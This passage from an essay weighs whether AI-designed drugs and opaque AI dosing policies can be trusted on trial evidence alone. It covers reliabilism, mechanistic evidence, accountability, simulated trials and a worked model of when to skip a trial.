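*P(next results are trustworthy | the process is reliable) > P(next results are trustworthy | an unreliable process was right by luck)*

In other words, past success predicts future success better if it came from a reliable process than from luck. Grote objects that this standard is very low. If an old program chose the right dose half the time and a new one did 55 per cent of the time, the new one might count as reliable, even though no hospital should use it. The four kinds of evidence are more demanding, but Durán and Jongsma don't say how much of each is enough. Grote therefore considers computational reliabilism a promising research programme but not yet a complete theory.

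The difference between London's approach and Durán and Jongsma's doesn't matter much for drug K, because the case for the pill rests on its own trial. It matters more for a dosing policy, because nobody can run a trial of each new recommendation in advance. Doctors have to rely on the process that produces the recommendations, so they need the kind of evidence that Durán and Jongsma describe.

### Why a reliable result does not settle what to do

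Durán and Jongsma qualify their view by adding that reliability can justify a doctor in believing a result, but doesn't by itself justify acting on it.

They imagine an algorithm that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It reports a raised risk, and everyone agrees that it is reliable. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, because waiting could be fatal. Others would wait for the first symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and many of these babies would never become ill. Both groups are trying to put safety first. Even with a reliable prediction, doctors still have to decide how to weigh the harm of treating a healthy baby against the harm of treating a sick one too late.

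Patients also have different priorities. A system might rank treatments by how long they extend life, while a patient cares more about avoiding pain. Durán and Jongsma want such systems to offer several options, and doctors to discuss the risks and benefits of each with the patient. To do this, doctors need to be able to explain what the treatments would mean for the patient, but they don't need to explain how the algorithm ranked them.

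The same limit applies to drug K. A frail 90-year-old might reasonably refuse it if it caused constant nausea, no matter how good the trial was. But she might refuse a drug with a well-known mechanism for the same reason. Durán and Jongsma's limit is a reason to leave the decision with doctors and patients, but it doesn't support withholding the drug until somebody can explain how it works.

*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) raises a different difficulty. It accepts that opaque AI is no worse than other gaps in medical knowledge if only medical outcomes matter. But some medical decisions are also about fairness, and people who lose out may be owed reasons. If an opaque program ranked patients for a kidney transplant, a patient at the bottom of the list could fairly ask why. A trial showing that the program saved more lives overall would not fully answer that question. Drug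 K raises this problem only if there isn't enough of it for everyone.

### From opaque drugs to opaque AI

London wrote about AI systems that diagnose and predict. He compared them to drugs whose mechanisms are not understood, to argue that opaque software could be acceptable too. His argument is stronger for an AI-designed molecule, because the molecule is itself a drug and no comparison is necessary.

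Ratti and Zuchowski examine the comparison between drugs and machine learning systems. Both have the three features that London identified: people know them through associations, have little theory about them, and can't see how they work. Trials have proved a good way to manage these problems for drugs, but researchers learned this from experience. The three features don't guarantee that trials will work, even for drugs, so the fact that AI shares them doesn't show that trials will work for AI.

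Ratti and Zuchowski conclude that the analogy suggests a method but does not prove that the method will succeed. They compare it to the work of the physicist George Gamow, who in the 1950s treated the relationship between DNA and proteins as a code that translates an alphabet of four letters into one of twenty. This gave biologists a fruitful way to investigate the relationship. Similarly, Ratti and Zuchowski think that AI researchers can take a way of testing from medicine. They note that London is ambiguous about whether he is comparing AI with molecules or comparing the ways people test each, but they think he means the latter.

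On their account, researchers testing a drug gradually learn not only whether it works but also which dose to give and when, which patients benefit, and which outcomes improve over what period. This information establishes the conditions under which the drug works, and helps a doctor judge whether her own patient is similar enough for the results to apply. The equivalent for an AI system would cover the data and equipment behind it, its performance in different groups of patients, and the decisions it is meant to support. People would then know where they can rely on the system, even though it would remain as opaque as before.

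Such boundaries are harder to draw for software than for drugs. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) agrees that researchers can show an AI system is effective without knowing its "active ingredient", but notes that drugs usually have a stable composition, whereas AI systems change over time and depend on their surroundings. This is Grote's main objection to London. People often assume that a drug trial's results will hold in ordinary practice, at least if the trial included the relevant kinds of patients, but an AI model may fail in another hospital in the same city because that hospital uses different cameras or labels its data differently. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during its development, but at a hospital in Thailand it couldn't grade many of the images because of poor lighting.

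Drug K would be much less sensitive to such differences, because the pill is the same in every hospital. It might still work differently in patients with other diets, genes or illnesses, and Grote acknowledges that philosophers disagree about how far drug trials generalise. But this problem affects all drugs, including those that chemists design by hand.

The AI system's opacity can still cause problems before the trial. *AI in Drug Discovery* describes how this opacity complicates choosing a biological target and predicting toxic effects. Developers may then put more bad molecules into early trials, at some risk to volunteers. This risk calls for caution in phase 1, but it does not weaken the result of a successful phase 3 trial.

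A doctor can also say more about drug K than about an opaque recommendation. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argues that good care requires doctors to be able to explain the treatments they recommend, and treats lithium as an objection he has to answer. If an AI system picks a treatment for one patient, her doctor may have no reason to offer except that the system chose it. With drug K, the doctor can tell her that she has the disease researchers studied, that the pill greatly reduced deaths and dialysis, and which side effects to expect. Chan might still be dissatisfied, because he thinks doctors sometimes need a rough idea of how a treatment works to manage its side effects without undermining it.

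For a dosing policy, London's argument needs the extra premise that the policy will perform in the next hospital as it did in the trial. Even if engineers keep the policy fixed, patients, laboratory equipment and staff habits differ between hospitals and change over time. The premise may still be true, but each hospital would need to check it repeatedly.

### The objection that old drugs had decades of use

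One could accept everything London says about aspirin and lithium and still doubt that these examples support the use of drug K. Doctors had given aspirin and lithium to millions of patients over decades before people cited them as drugs we can accept without understanding how they work. Drug K has been given to only a thousand patients over three years. Durán and Jongsma list a track record as one of four reasons for trust, and a new treatment has barely any track record.

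One reply is that drugs that now have long track records were also new at one point. The first person to take ether could not rely on a known mechanism, a track record or a trial. Patients who take drug K after a phase 3 trial would have far better evidence than Morton's ether patients did.

Long use is also weaker evidence than it seems. Doctors bled patients for about two thousand years, believing it helped. Even when a drug works, people may be very slow to notice its dangers. Parents had been giving children aspirin for about 80 years when researchers linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness that damages the brain and liver. The link hadn't been obvious, despite millions of doses, because nobody had systematically compared sick children who took aspirin with sick children who didn't.

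But the Reye's case also supports the objection. Drug K's trial would almost certainly have missed a harm that rare. Drug K lacks a long record of use in many patients, and an explanation of how it works would not supply one. A new pill with a perfectly understood mechanism would also have been tested on only a thousand patients. If a short track record is the problem, the natural remedy is to release the pill gradually and follow the people who take it.

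But an explanation could sometimes compensate for a short history, because knowing a drug's mechanism lets doctors draw on the track record of older drugs that work the same way. Without a known mechanism, the first patients to take drug K would face more uncertainty than the first patients to take a new drug from a familiar class. London's argument can allow for this if unexplained drugs are tested in longer and larger studies. For patients who would otherwise face dialysis or death, the extra uncertainty might well be worth accepting.

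## The view that people must also understand why a treatment works

Drug K's trial shows that the pill works, but some philosophers and scientists also want people to know why. Under the strict version of this view, patients could not take drug K until someone could explain why it works, while under the milder version they could take it in the meantime.

Hardly anyone defends the strict version for drugs, perhaps because it would rule out lithium. *Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011) examines the closest position, the "mechanistic stance", on which researchers may conclude that one thing causes another only if they have identified the mechanism. Both this stance and its opposite, the "black box stance", appear in epidemiology, the study of disease in populations. The mechanistic stance is about conclusions rather than treatments. Someone who took it would deny that the trial had established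 that drug K works, but could still let dying patients take the drug, because people often have to act before they are sure.

The milder version of this view is much older than AI. In 1865, the French physiologist Claude Bernard wrote that scientific medicine could not stop at remedies that experience supports, but must also study how they work (quoted in Williamson 2019, *Establishing causal claims in medicine*).

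### The oracle

In October 2026, the computer scientist Hoda Heidari and the philosopher Aydin Mohseni published a detailed defence of the milder version. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly. If people ask for a vaccine against a new virus, the oracle gives them one that works but doesn't explain why, and they may be unable to work this out for themselves. Heidari and Mohseni think people should use the vaccine. But in a world that relied on the oracle, nobody could explain the vaccine or carry on if the oracle disappeared. People would have plenty of knowledge but would have lost their understanding, which Heidari and Mohseni consider one of the aims of science.

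The oracle never makes mistakes, and Heidari and Mohseni assume throughout that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers. Their argument doesn't depend on AI being unreliable, so better AI systems would not refute it.

They divide understanding into three parts:

- Comprehension is the ability to explain a claim, along with its assumptions, methods and limits. For drug K, this would include explaining how the pill protects kidneys.
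- Critical assessment is the ability to challenge a claim and reject it if necessary. If the AI system recommended doubling the dose, kidney specialists would need to be able to argue with it.
- Capability retention means that researchers keep the skills to do such work without depending wholly on a particular AI system.

A community can share these abilities among its members, as long as they pass them on to the next generation. Heidari and Mohseni think that people can often still comprehend what AI produces, and that relying on AI too much is more likely to erode the other two abilities.

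People who hold this view give three reasons why understanding matters. It is valuable in itself, it helps people foresee and correct failures, and a society can't really govern what it doesn't understand. A patient whose kidneys are failing might reasonably care only about the second reason.

### Verified and understood findings

Drug K is what Heidari and Mohseni call verified but not understood, because it has passed its trial but nobody can explain how it works. Even a verified finding can be false. They worry that AI systems will produce verified findings faster than people can absorb them, so that people understand a shrinking share of what they use. They propose four rules for managing the gap:

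- Scientists who publish a result that AI found should state whether any human can explain why it holds.
- Scientists whose argument relies on a finding that nobody understands should disclose this.
- Funders should pay for research that explains verified findings, and institutions should give researchers credit for it.
- This research should begin with findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, findings that many others depend on, and findings that affect people's decisions about what to pursue.

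Heidari and Mohseni allow doctors to use a treatment before anyone understands it, provided it has succeeded in clinical trials, and they don't regard this as an exception to their rules. Explaining drug K would be a high priority, since thousands of people would take it for years. But the rules set no deadline for explaining it, so drug K, like lithium, could remain unexplained for decades.

The "urgent-need track" is for a different situation, in which the research is so urgent that people skip the work of understanding. Suppose a new virus is killing thousands of people a day, and an AI system could find a treatment much sooner if it ran the experiments and interpreted the results alone. Heidari and Mohseni would permit this on four conditions. The stakes must be exceptional. The people affected, or their legitimate representatives, must decide democratically to set understanding aside.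 Researchers must disclose that this was done. They must also give these results priority in later work to explain them. Humans must still decide which questions matter and what the findings mean. Drug K doesn't need this track if people designed its trial and interpreted the results.

Heidari and Mohseni concede that explaining treatments that already work takes money away from finding new ones, but they think their three reasons justify the cost. Someone who cares only about patients' health would want evidence that explanations lead to better treatment.

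### The Russo–Williamson thesis

Heidari and Mohseni accept that trials can show that a treatment works. Other philosophers have asked what else people need to know to draw that conclusion. Russo and Williamson (2007) argued in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* that health scientists base causal claims partly on evidence of physical mechanisms. According to the Russo–Williamson thesis, establishing that a treatment causes an improvement normally requires showing both that the two are correlated and that a mechanism links them and can account for the correlation.

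Williamson defines correlation strictly. Let *A* be whether a patient takes drug K, *B* whether the patient avoids death and dialysis for three years, and *C* everything else that might plausibly explain the difference, such as age. *A* and *B* are correlated in his sense if:

*P(B | A, C) ≠ P(B | C)*

In other words, among patients who are alike in every respect that *C* covers, those who took the pill have a different chance of a good outcome from those who didn't. The pill still may not be the cause, because *C* may omit something that nobody suspected or the link may not be causal. For example, diagnoses of "consumption" and "phthisis" go together perfectly because both words mean tuberculosis. A cause produces its effect through some mechanism, so Williamson concludes that establishing the cause requires establishing that a mechanism exists.

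Williamson gives the example of mobile phones and cancer. The International Agency for Research on Cancer found that in the largest study, people who spent the most time on calls had higher rates of certain cancers, and a large Swedish study had similar results. But the evidence for any mechanism by which phones could cause cancer was weak. According to Williamson, the agency therefore considered chance or bias the most likely explanation, though it did not rule out a causal link.

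The medical researcher Jeremy Howick objects that doctors accepted aspirin, general anaesthesia and deep brain stimulation for advanced Parkinson's disease because of clinical studies, without knowing how these treatments worked. Williamson doubts that studies alone persuaded doctors, but he accepts that they could have. His thesis requires people to establish that a mechanism exists, not to know its details, and good trials can establish this by eliminating every other explanation. He says this requires enough independent, high-quality studies that mostly agree and show a large effect. Researchers must also have ruled out other explanations, such as one outcome improving by chance because they measured so many, and there must be no other evidence against a mechanism.

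Drug K does well on this list. Its trial was large and randomised, and the effect was enormous. Its main weakness is that it has had only one such trial. A second independent trial could make up for this as well as an explanation could, so the thesis doesn't require anyone to explain drug K before patients take it.

Williamson says that studies very rarely meet all these conditions, and finds hardly any examples in the cancer agency's evaluations. But the agency investigates suspected causes of cancer, and researchers can't ethically expose people to those at random. Large randomised trials are routine for new drugs, so drug studies may meet his conditions much more easily.

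Williamson uses two cases to argue that, even if trials can supply both kinds of evidence, the thesis adds something to ordinary evidence-based medicine, which ranks trials above mechanisms. In a tongue-in-cheek trial from 2001, a researcher randomly divided the records of patients who had had bloodstream infections between 1990 and 1996, and someone then said a prayer for one group. The patients in that group had had shorter fevers and hospital stays, years before the prayer. Williamson thinks people should reject the result because established science rules out any mechanism for it. Established science doesn't rule out a mechanism for drug K. Nobody knows how the pill works, but pills can affect kidneys in many ways.

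The other case is a machine that adds oxygen to the blood of newborn babies whose lungs are too immature to do so. Early non-randomised studies suggested that it raised survival from about 20 to about 80 per cent, and doctors knew exactly how it worked. Researchers still ran at least five randomised trials, and babies in the control groups died. Williamson thinks the trials were arguably unnecessary, so his thesis can reduce the demand for trials as well as add to it.

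A defender of evidence-based medicine could reject the prayer result too, by arguing that prayer was so unlikely to change the past that one trial shouldn't persuade anyone. Williamson finds this argument too subjective, since people can disagree about how unlikely an effect was before the trial. But deciding that no mechanism could exist also takes judgment, at least in less absurd cases.

Some critics think that either kind of evidence can be enough on its own. Others expect that requiring mechanistic evidence would delay useful drugs, or help companies that have weak trials but a persuasive explanation of how their drug works. Landes and Auker-Howlett (2024) acknowledge in *Current philosophical perspectives on drug approval in the real world* that evidence-based medicine remains the dominant approach among specialists in medical methods.

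### Mechanistic evidence in drug approval

In *The use of mechanistic evidence in drug approval*, Aronson, La Caze and colleagues (2018) apply this thinking to regulators. They call drug approval a hard case for their view, because regulators almost always have randomised trials. But they report that approval committees receive detailed analyses of the trials before they meet, while mechanisms tend to come up during the meeting, as experts' opinions. They recommend analysing the mechanistic evidence just as systematically and giving it to the committee alongside the trials. Committees could still approve a drug without knowing why it works.

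One of their examples is quetiapine, a drug for schizophrenia that companies also tested against depression. The trials followed the accepted standard of adding up patients' scores for symptoms such as sadness, poor appetite and poor sleep. Patients on quetiapine improved, but by far the largest improvement was in sleep. The drug made 25 to 40 per cent of them drowsy, compared with 6 per cent on placebo, and it seemed to work within a week, faster than expected. Its sedative effect may have made it look like a better antidepressant than it was.

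Something similar could happen even with drug K's endpoint. Doctors decide when to start dialysis partly by measuring creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood as kidneys fail. A drug that lowered creatinine without protecting the kidneys might lead doctors to start dialysis later. The drug would then appear to help patients, even in a blinded trial. Knowing how drug K worked would help reviewers judge whether this had happened, but counting deaths separately would help too.

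### What understanding might do for patients

A common practical argument for understanding why a treatment works is that it helps doctors apply a trial's results to people who weren't in the trial. Pérez-González and Rocca (2022), in *Evidence of Biological Mechanisms and Health Predictions*, note that many authors consider mechanisms crucial for this. Williamson thinks people can apply a finding from one group to another if they have good evidence that similar mechanisms operate in both. For example, the chemical d-limonene causes cancer in male rats, but the process partly depends on a protein that only male rats have. The International Agency for Research on Cancer therefore did not conclude that d-limonene causes cancer in humans.

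Aronson and colleagues describe a similar problem with the blood thinner enoxaparin. Doctors usually set the dose by total body weight, but lean body weight better predicts how fast the body clears the drug. The difference hardly matters in the lean patients who often join trials, but an obese patient could get a toxic dose.

The enoxaparin example is about how the body removes a drug, not how the drug helps. Researchers could use ordinary early trials to learn how the body removes drug K, and adjust the dose for patients with damaged livers, even if nobody knew how it protected kidneys. So some of the most useful knowledge about mechanisms may be available for a drug that people would still call unexplained.

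Howick doubts that mechanisms are a good basis for applying results to new groups, partly because people's knowledge of them is often incomplete. Williamson replies that researchers can sometimes show that two groups are similar without knowing every detail, for instance by finding the same effect in many different populations.

Understanding how a treatment works could also help people work out why it fails. Aronson and colleagues discuss dalcetrapib, a drug that raises HDL, or "good", cholesterol. In a trial of 15,871 patients at high risk of heart disease, it did not reduce heart attacks and similar events compared with a placebo. A later genetic study offered a possible explanation. These events were 39 per cent less common on the drug in patients with one version of a gene, and 27 per cent more common in patients with another. But even a plausible explanation of a failure needs testing.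 When researchers tested dalcetrapib in about 6,000 patients with the favourable version, the reduction in events was too small to rule out chance.

Side effects are even harder to explain. Aronson and colleagues point out that most of them occur because a drug acts on something other than its intended target. If chemists discovered how drug K protects kidneys, they might still not know why it damaged a patient's liver.

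Heidari and Mohseni add that people need to understand why a treatment works so that they can contest decisions and manage without the AI system. If the system that designed drug K disappeared, chemists could still make the pill from its formula, but they might not be able to design a replacement for patients who couldn't tolerate it. Losing an opaque dosing policy would be worse, because a hospital that had relied on one for ten years might have few doctors left who were used to choosing the dose themselves.

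### Interpretable AI and the doctors who use it

London argued that choosing an AI system that doctors can understand over a more accurate opaque one could lead to avoidable deaths. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that choosing the opaque system could too. Patients benefit from a system only if doctors respond to it well, and research suggests that experts are more likely to reject good advice from a system that seems opaque to them.

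In the earlier example, an opaque program detects 475 of 500 cancers and one that doctors can follow detects 450. If doctors dismiss one in ten of the opaque program's correct warnings but only one in fifty of the other's, they will act on about 428 cancers with the opaque program and 441 with the one they can follow, so the less accurate program would help more patients.

Hatherley and colleagues expect that some opaque systems could bring large benefits, and they don't reject such systems. They report a stricter view from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who holds that nobody should use an opaque system for high-stakes decisions unless it is clear that no interpretable one can match its accuracy.

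They disagree with London less than it seems, because both sides care about what happens to patients. A trial could randomly assign hospitals to one program or the other and count the deaths. The argument is also weak for drug K, which has the same effect in the body whether or not the doctor can explain it, though some doctors might be reluctant to prescribe a drug they can't explain.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022), in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, argue that explanations can complement trials, because developers can use them to discard implausible models before testing on patients. They also reject the comparison with drugs that doctors prescribe without knowing how they work. An AI system, they say, may be more like an X-ray machine than a pill, and hospitals let only specialists operate X-ray machines because someone has to know how the machines can go wrong. They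 add that medicine's tolerance of unexplained drugs doesn't make the lack of explanation desirable.

### Who answers for an opaque system

Explanations also matter for accountability. In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Koskinen (2023) observes that scientists can't check everything their colleagues do, so they have to trust them. She distinguishes trust from reliance because a colleague can betray a scientist, for example by faking data, whereas a faulty instrument can only disappoint her. When scientists use an instrument they don't understand, they are trusting the people who built it, just as someone crossing a bridge trusts its engineers.

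Koskinen argues that with some AI systems, nobody can take fully informed responsibility for how the system works, because the calculations are too fast and complex for anyone to follow, including the developers. Testing can show that such a system is reliable, and she agrees that scientists justify using these systems this way in practice. But in her view, testing doesn't give them a person to trust. She concludes that philosophers lack a satisfactory account of science that uses opaque AI, though she doesn't conclude that scientists should stop using it.

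Hatherley makes a similar point about patients in *Limits of trust in medical AI*. A burglar may rely on a homeowner to leave for work at nine, but he doesn't trust her the way a patient trusts his doctor of 15 years. The doctor has goodwill and a duty towards the patient, and an AI system has neither. If the system makes a fatal mistake, people will blame its designers, the doctor or the hospital. Hatherley fears that patients will lose something valuable if doctors increasingly defer to such systems.

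Chemists are responsible for drug K's purity, investigators for the trial, and a doctor for each prescription. Nobody can explain how the drug works, but the same is true of lithium. An opaque dosing policy leaves a larger gap in accountability, because the doctor who signs for a dose may be unable to give any reason for that particular dose.

### Doctors already depend on experts they cannot check

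One reply is that this kind of dependence is normal. A family doctor can't check the chemistry of the pills she prescribes or the statistics behind them. The philosopher Ortmann argues that depending on AI is no different, and that people only need to have established that it is reliable.

Heidari and Mohseni answer that when a doctor relies on a chemist, somebody still understands the chemistry, and others can question that person, disagree with them and hold them responsible. When nobody understands an AI system's output, there is no such person. They say reliability may be enough for knowledge but not for understanding.

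They compare this with the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Two mathematicians proved it in the 1970s with a computer that checked more cases than any person could. Others debated whether this was a proof, and came to accept it partly because humans had devised the strategy and could understand the program. An AI-generated proof might have no strategy that any human understands.

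This is a good answer to the claim that nothing would be lost, but it gives a patient no reason to refuse drug K. It also doesn't distinguish drug K from lithium, since no expert can explain lithium either. The difference may be scale. Psychiatrists have had decades to learn how to use one unexplained drug safely. If AI systems produced a hundred such drugs in a few years, specialists might explain only a handful, and would have to choose which to study first.

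## The view that good predictions can replace some trials

About 240 of the patients on placebo in drug K's three-year trial would have avoided death and dialysis if they had taken the pill. So would many patients outside the trial, who had to wait for the FDA to approve the drug. Researchers ran the trial because nobody knew this in advance. But if an AI system could have predicted the result almost perfectly, people would have learned very little from the trial, while patients died or went on dialysis who could have been helped by the drug.

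Some people hold a third view, that regulators should accept good predictions in place of some trials because trials delay treatment. Schiller, who co-wrote a University of Southern California white paper on reforming the FDA, told a US Senate committee that a drug takes nine years on average to get from the start of phase 1 to an application for approval. But about 90 per cent of drugs never make it through all the trials, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Approval for AI-Designed Drugs Probably Isn't That Far Away* (2026). If doctors had given patients all of these drugs at the start of phase 1, most of those patients would have taken a drug that later failed. The argument from delay therefore depends on how well people can predict which drugs will succeed.

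### How much testing advocates would drop

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He thinks trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge trials to judge it.

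A trial needs far fewer patients to detect a large effect than a small one. Suppose 40 per cent of patients with some disease die each year. If a drug halves that rate, researchers need about 80 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual level of statistical significance. If the drug only lowers the rate to 38 per cent, they need about 9,300 in each group.

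Amodei expects the whole process to take about a year for drugs that work very well. He points to the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which regulators cleared in nine months and, he argues, could have cleared in about two. COVID vaccines were a favourable case for fast testing because people fall ill within days of infection, whereas kidneys can take years to fail. Amodei proposes shortening trials, not ending them. He adds that better laboratory models or simulations might reduce how often developers have to test revised drugs in patients.

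In an essay on AI policy from June 2026, Amodei is more specific. He wants regulators to start deciding what it would take for them to accept AI simulation or analysis in areas such as these:

- predicting how the body handles a drug and how the drug affects the body;
- predicting toxicity, so that developers don't have to test on several animal species;
- choosing doses, so that trials don't have to cover a wide range of them;
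- validating biomarkers, which are measurable signs of a disease or of a response to treatment;
- "synthetic control arms", in which data or models stand in for some of the patients in the comparison group;
- developing surrogate endpoints, especially for ageing and for diseases that destroy nerve cells.

Synthetic control arms and surrogate endpoints would change phase 3 the most. If researchers compare real patients taking a drug with modelled patients who aren't, they lose the protection of random assignment. Amodei also wants "more radical and flexible" routes to approval for treatments that work extremely well, but he doesn't say what evidence those routes would require.

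He is partly worried about volume. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that AI will speed up drug discovery so much that the approval pipeline will jam. Marginal Revolution's *AI and the FDA* (2025) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who expects that before 2030 single companies will announce ten "computationally validated" drugs in a week, while the FDA's backlog reaches a record.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind and the drug company Isomorphic Labs, would wait longer before dropping any tests. According to Hvylya's *Hassabis Outlines a Two-Step Strategy for AI to Transform Drug Discovery*, he thinks perhaps a dozen AI drugs must first get through the whole existing process. Regulators could then check the models' past predictions against the results, and might eventually drop animal tests and speed up the trials that set doses. They would also need to know how many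 AI drugs had failed, because 12 approvals from 15 attempts would be extraordinary, but drug companies already manage about 12 from 100.

### Simulated trials

In a simulated trial, a program predicts how virtual patients would respond to a drug. *Advancing in Silico Clinical Trials for Regulatory Adoption and Innovation*, a white paper on the method, describes its potential for "reducing, refining, and partially replacing" trials in animals and people.

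Companies build virtual patients in different ways. BioinvestGPT, in Copenhagen, uses DNA sequencing to simulate a body that meets a trial's entry criteria, then tests a model of the drug on it. QuantHealth, in Tel Aviv, uses data from ordinary medical care to predict each patient's response, according to Infobae's *Crean pacientes virtuales para probar medicamentos antes de los ensayos reales* (2026). Some simulations take a month or less.

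In July 2026, BioinvestGPT gave Reuters its forecasts for several prominent trials before the results were out. By October, five of six had been right, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*. Forecasting unknown results is a much harder test than matching old ones, but someone who tossed a coin for each trial would get at least five out of six right about 11 per cent of the time.

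The kind of mistake also matters. All three forecasts that a drug would fail or do little were right, but one of the three forecasts of success was wrong. Two vaccines succeeded as predicted, while Novartis's pelacarsen did not. Pelacarsen lowers the level of a cholesterol carrier in the blood, but Novartis said in September that it had not reduced major heart attacks or strokes in the patients it was meant to protect. A regulator who relied on these forecasts would have wrongly approved one of the three products predicted to succeed.

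Companies mostly sell simulations to help drugmakers decide which trials to run. QuantHealth's chief medical officer, Francisco Beca, told Reuters that the aim should be to run fewer trials that are going to fail. Using simulations this way is safer than replacing trials, because patients in ordinary care still get only drugs that have passed a trial. It could still lead to deaths if a company abandoned a good drug because a program wrongly predicted that it would fail, and nobody would find out about the mistake.

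Drug K would be difficult to simulate, as it would be to test on a kidney chip, because nobody knows which process the model has to include. A program that compares drug K statistically with older drugs could still make a prediction, but it would have little relevant data if drug K works in a new way.

Digital twins are a more modest use of the same idea. Each twin is a model of one real participant that predicts how that person's disease would progress without the drug. Carroll, in *Expediting Drug Development of Novel Therapeutics*, suggests that twins may soon let trials use fewer people, or even none. In the version that TechTarget describes, researchers still assign real patients at random. They use the twins' predictions only to account for some of the differences between patients, which makes the drug's effect easier to see. If the predictions correlate at *r* with what happens to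 untreated patients, a trial that measures something like kidney function can reduce its number of patients by a fraction of roughly *r²*, which is a quarter when *r* is 0.5. If the predictions are worthless, the trial may be too small, but random assignment still keeps the comparison fair.

That safeguard disappears when digital twins replace the placebo group. Staff at the FDA's cancer centre were open to the idea but not ready to endorse it, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA 'Thinking Deeply' On 'Digital Twins' As Placebo Control*.

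### Scarce human data and slow diseases

Ruxandra Teslo, who co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, thinks that Amodei, in his optimism, confuses how often trials succeed with how fast they go. In her Asimov Press essay, she quotes him as saying on the podcast that trials will take one year. In the published transcript, the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, supposes this, and Amodei says that trials will go much faster but "not infinitely fast". But Amodei did suggest a year in 2024, so her criticism still applies to his view.

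Teslo first points out that developers train most AI systems for drug development on tests in cells and animals, which are imperfect guides to people. To predict trial results with near certainty, a system would need large amounts of good data from humans, which come from trials. She therefore wants many more small, early trials. She recommends Australia's approach, in which an ethics committee approves most early trials and the regulator only has to be notified. People in the industry told her that trials there start about twice as fast as in the United States.

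Dattani and Trefethen, who present the podcast *Hard Drugs*, are more hopeful about AI's ability to find new uses for old drugs, but they expect only a fraction of its suggestions to work in people. They also quote the biologist Claus Wilke on earlier overconfidence. Published papers gave the impression that researchers had solved several protein design problems between 2003 and 2009, but they were still working on all of them two decades later.

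Teslo also argues that even an excellent drug needs time to show its benefit. Her main example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and their responses to drugs predict women's so well that 83.7 per cent of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8 per cent across all diseases. But fractures are rare and unpredictable, so a trial typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

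This example also supports the argument about delay. Some patients never get a drug because companies won't pay for the trial that would prove it works. Teslo reports an estimate that getting a cancer treatment to market one year sooner would raise research investment by 7 to 23 per cent. She proposes better surrogate endpoints, such as bone density instead of fractures, though getting regulators to qualify that one took 12 years. She and Amodei agree on this more than her essay suggests, since he wants AI to help develop surrogates. They disagree about whether good predictions will speed up trials without changes to the institutions that run and regulate them.

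### What each trial is supposed to find out

Epstein and Niazi take a middle position in their August 2026 essay for the Petrie-Flom Center. They think regulators should state which uncertainty each major evidence requirement is meant to resolve, and insist on a randomised trial only if validated models or other evidence can't resolve it.

Their example of a trial that regulators can often drop is the effectiveness trial for a biosimilar, a near copy of a biologic medicine, which is a complex drug made in living cells. Earlier trials have shown that the original medicine helps patients, so the remaining uncertainty is whether the copy is similar enough to do the same. Modern instruments can compare the two in great detail. Another effectiveness trial may add very little, and might even be worse than the instruments at detecting a small difference, because patients' responses vary so much.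 Niazi has long argued for dropping such trials, and according to the essay, the FDA increasingly agrees.

They contrast this with their hypothetical Alzheimer's drug. It would be the first to use its mechanism, so a model couldn't show that it works by comparing it with a proven drug of the same kind.

Drug K is much more like the Alzheimer's drug. But suppose the FDA approves it, and an AI system then designs a version that is easier to swallow and dissolves into the same compound. The uncertainty is now whether the same amount reaches the blood, which a small study can measure. The case is harder if the system changes the molecule itself, because a small chemical change can make a drug useless or toxic. If nobody knows how the drug works, chemists would struggle to say which part of the molecule matters.

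Under Epstein and Niazi's rule, it is hard to decide when a model counts as validated. They want developers to test models against real patients' outcomes, so people will first trust models in fields where researchers have already run many trials. Treatments with new mechanisms, for which AI might be most valuable, will be the last to benefit. The rule also lacks a threshold for how accurate a prediction has to be before waiting for a trial does more harm than good.

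### How sure people would need to be

Suppose a disease affects 10,000 patients a year and kills 4,000 of them. An AI system proposes a drug that has a probability *p* of working. The drug would save 2,000 lives a year if it works and kill 300 more patients a year if it doesn't.

If the only alternative is never to use the drug, doctors should use it when the expected number of lives saved is above zero:

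*2,000p − 300(1 − p) > 0, so p > 300/2,300, or about 13%*

But doctors could also wait for a trial. Suppose a perfect trial takes two years, during which almost nobody gets the drug, and doctors then use it only if it works. Over ten years, the expected numbers of lives saved are:

*Immediate use: 10 × [2,000p − 300(1 − p)] = 23,000p − 3,000*

*Trial first: 8 × 2,000p = 16,000p*

Immediate use is better than running the trial first only if *7,000p > 3,000*, so *p* must exceed about 43 per cent. The threshold is higher because immediate use adds only two years of benefit if the drug is good but risks ten years of harm if it is bad. This assumes that without the trial, nobody ever learns that the drug has failed.

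More generally, let *T* be the number of years considered, *t* the length of the trial, *B* the lives a good drug saves each year and *H* the deaths a bad one causes. Immediate use wins if:

*p > TH / (TH + tB)*

Changing one assumption at a time can move the result a long way:

| Assumption | Probability needed for immediate use to win |
|---|---|
| Original example | 43% |
| The trial takes one year | 60% |
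| The trial takes five years | 23% |
| The period is 20 years instead of ten | 60% |
| A good drug saves 200 lives a year | 88% |
| A bad drug kills 1,000 more patients a year | 71% |
| Without a trial, doctors notice failure after one year and stop | 7% |

The last row matters most. In the example, annual deaths would fall to 2,000 if the drug worked and rise to 4,300 if it didn't, so doctors would probably notice the difference without a trial. A drug that saved 200 lives a year would be much harder to judge, because deaths might vary by that much from year to year. Amodei is therefore right that very effective drugs need less testing. But trials of such drugs are also quicker, because researchers can stop early when the benefit is overwhelming, and this weakens the case for skipping them.

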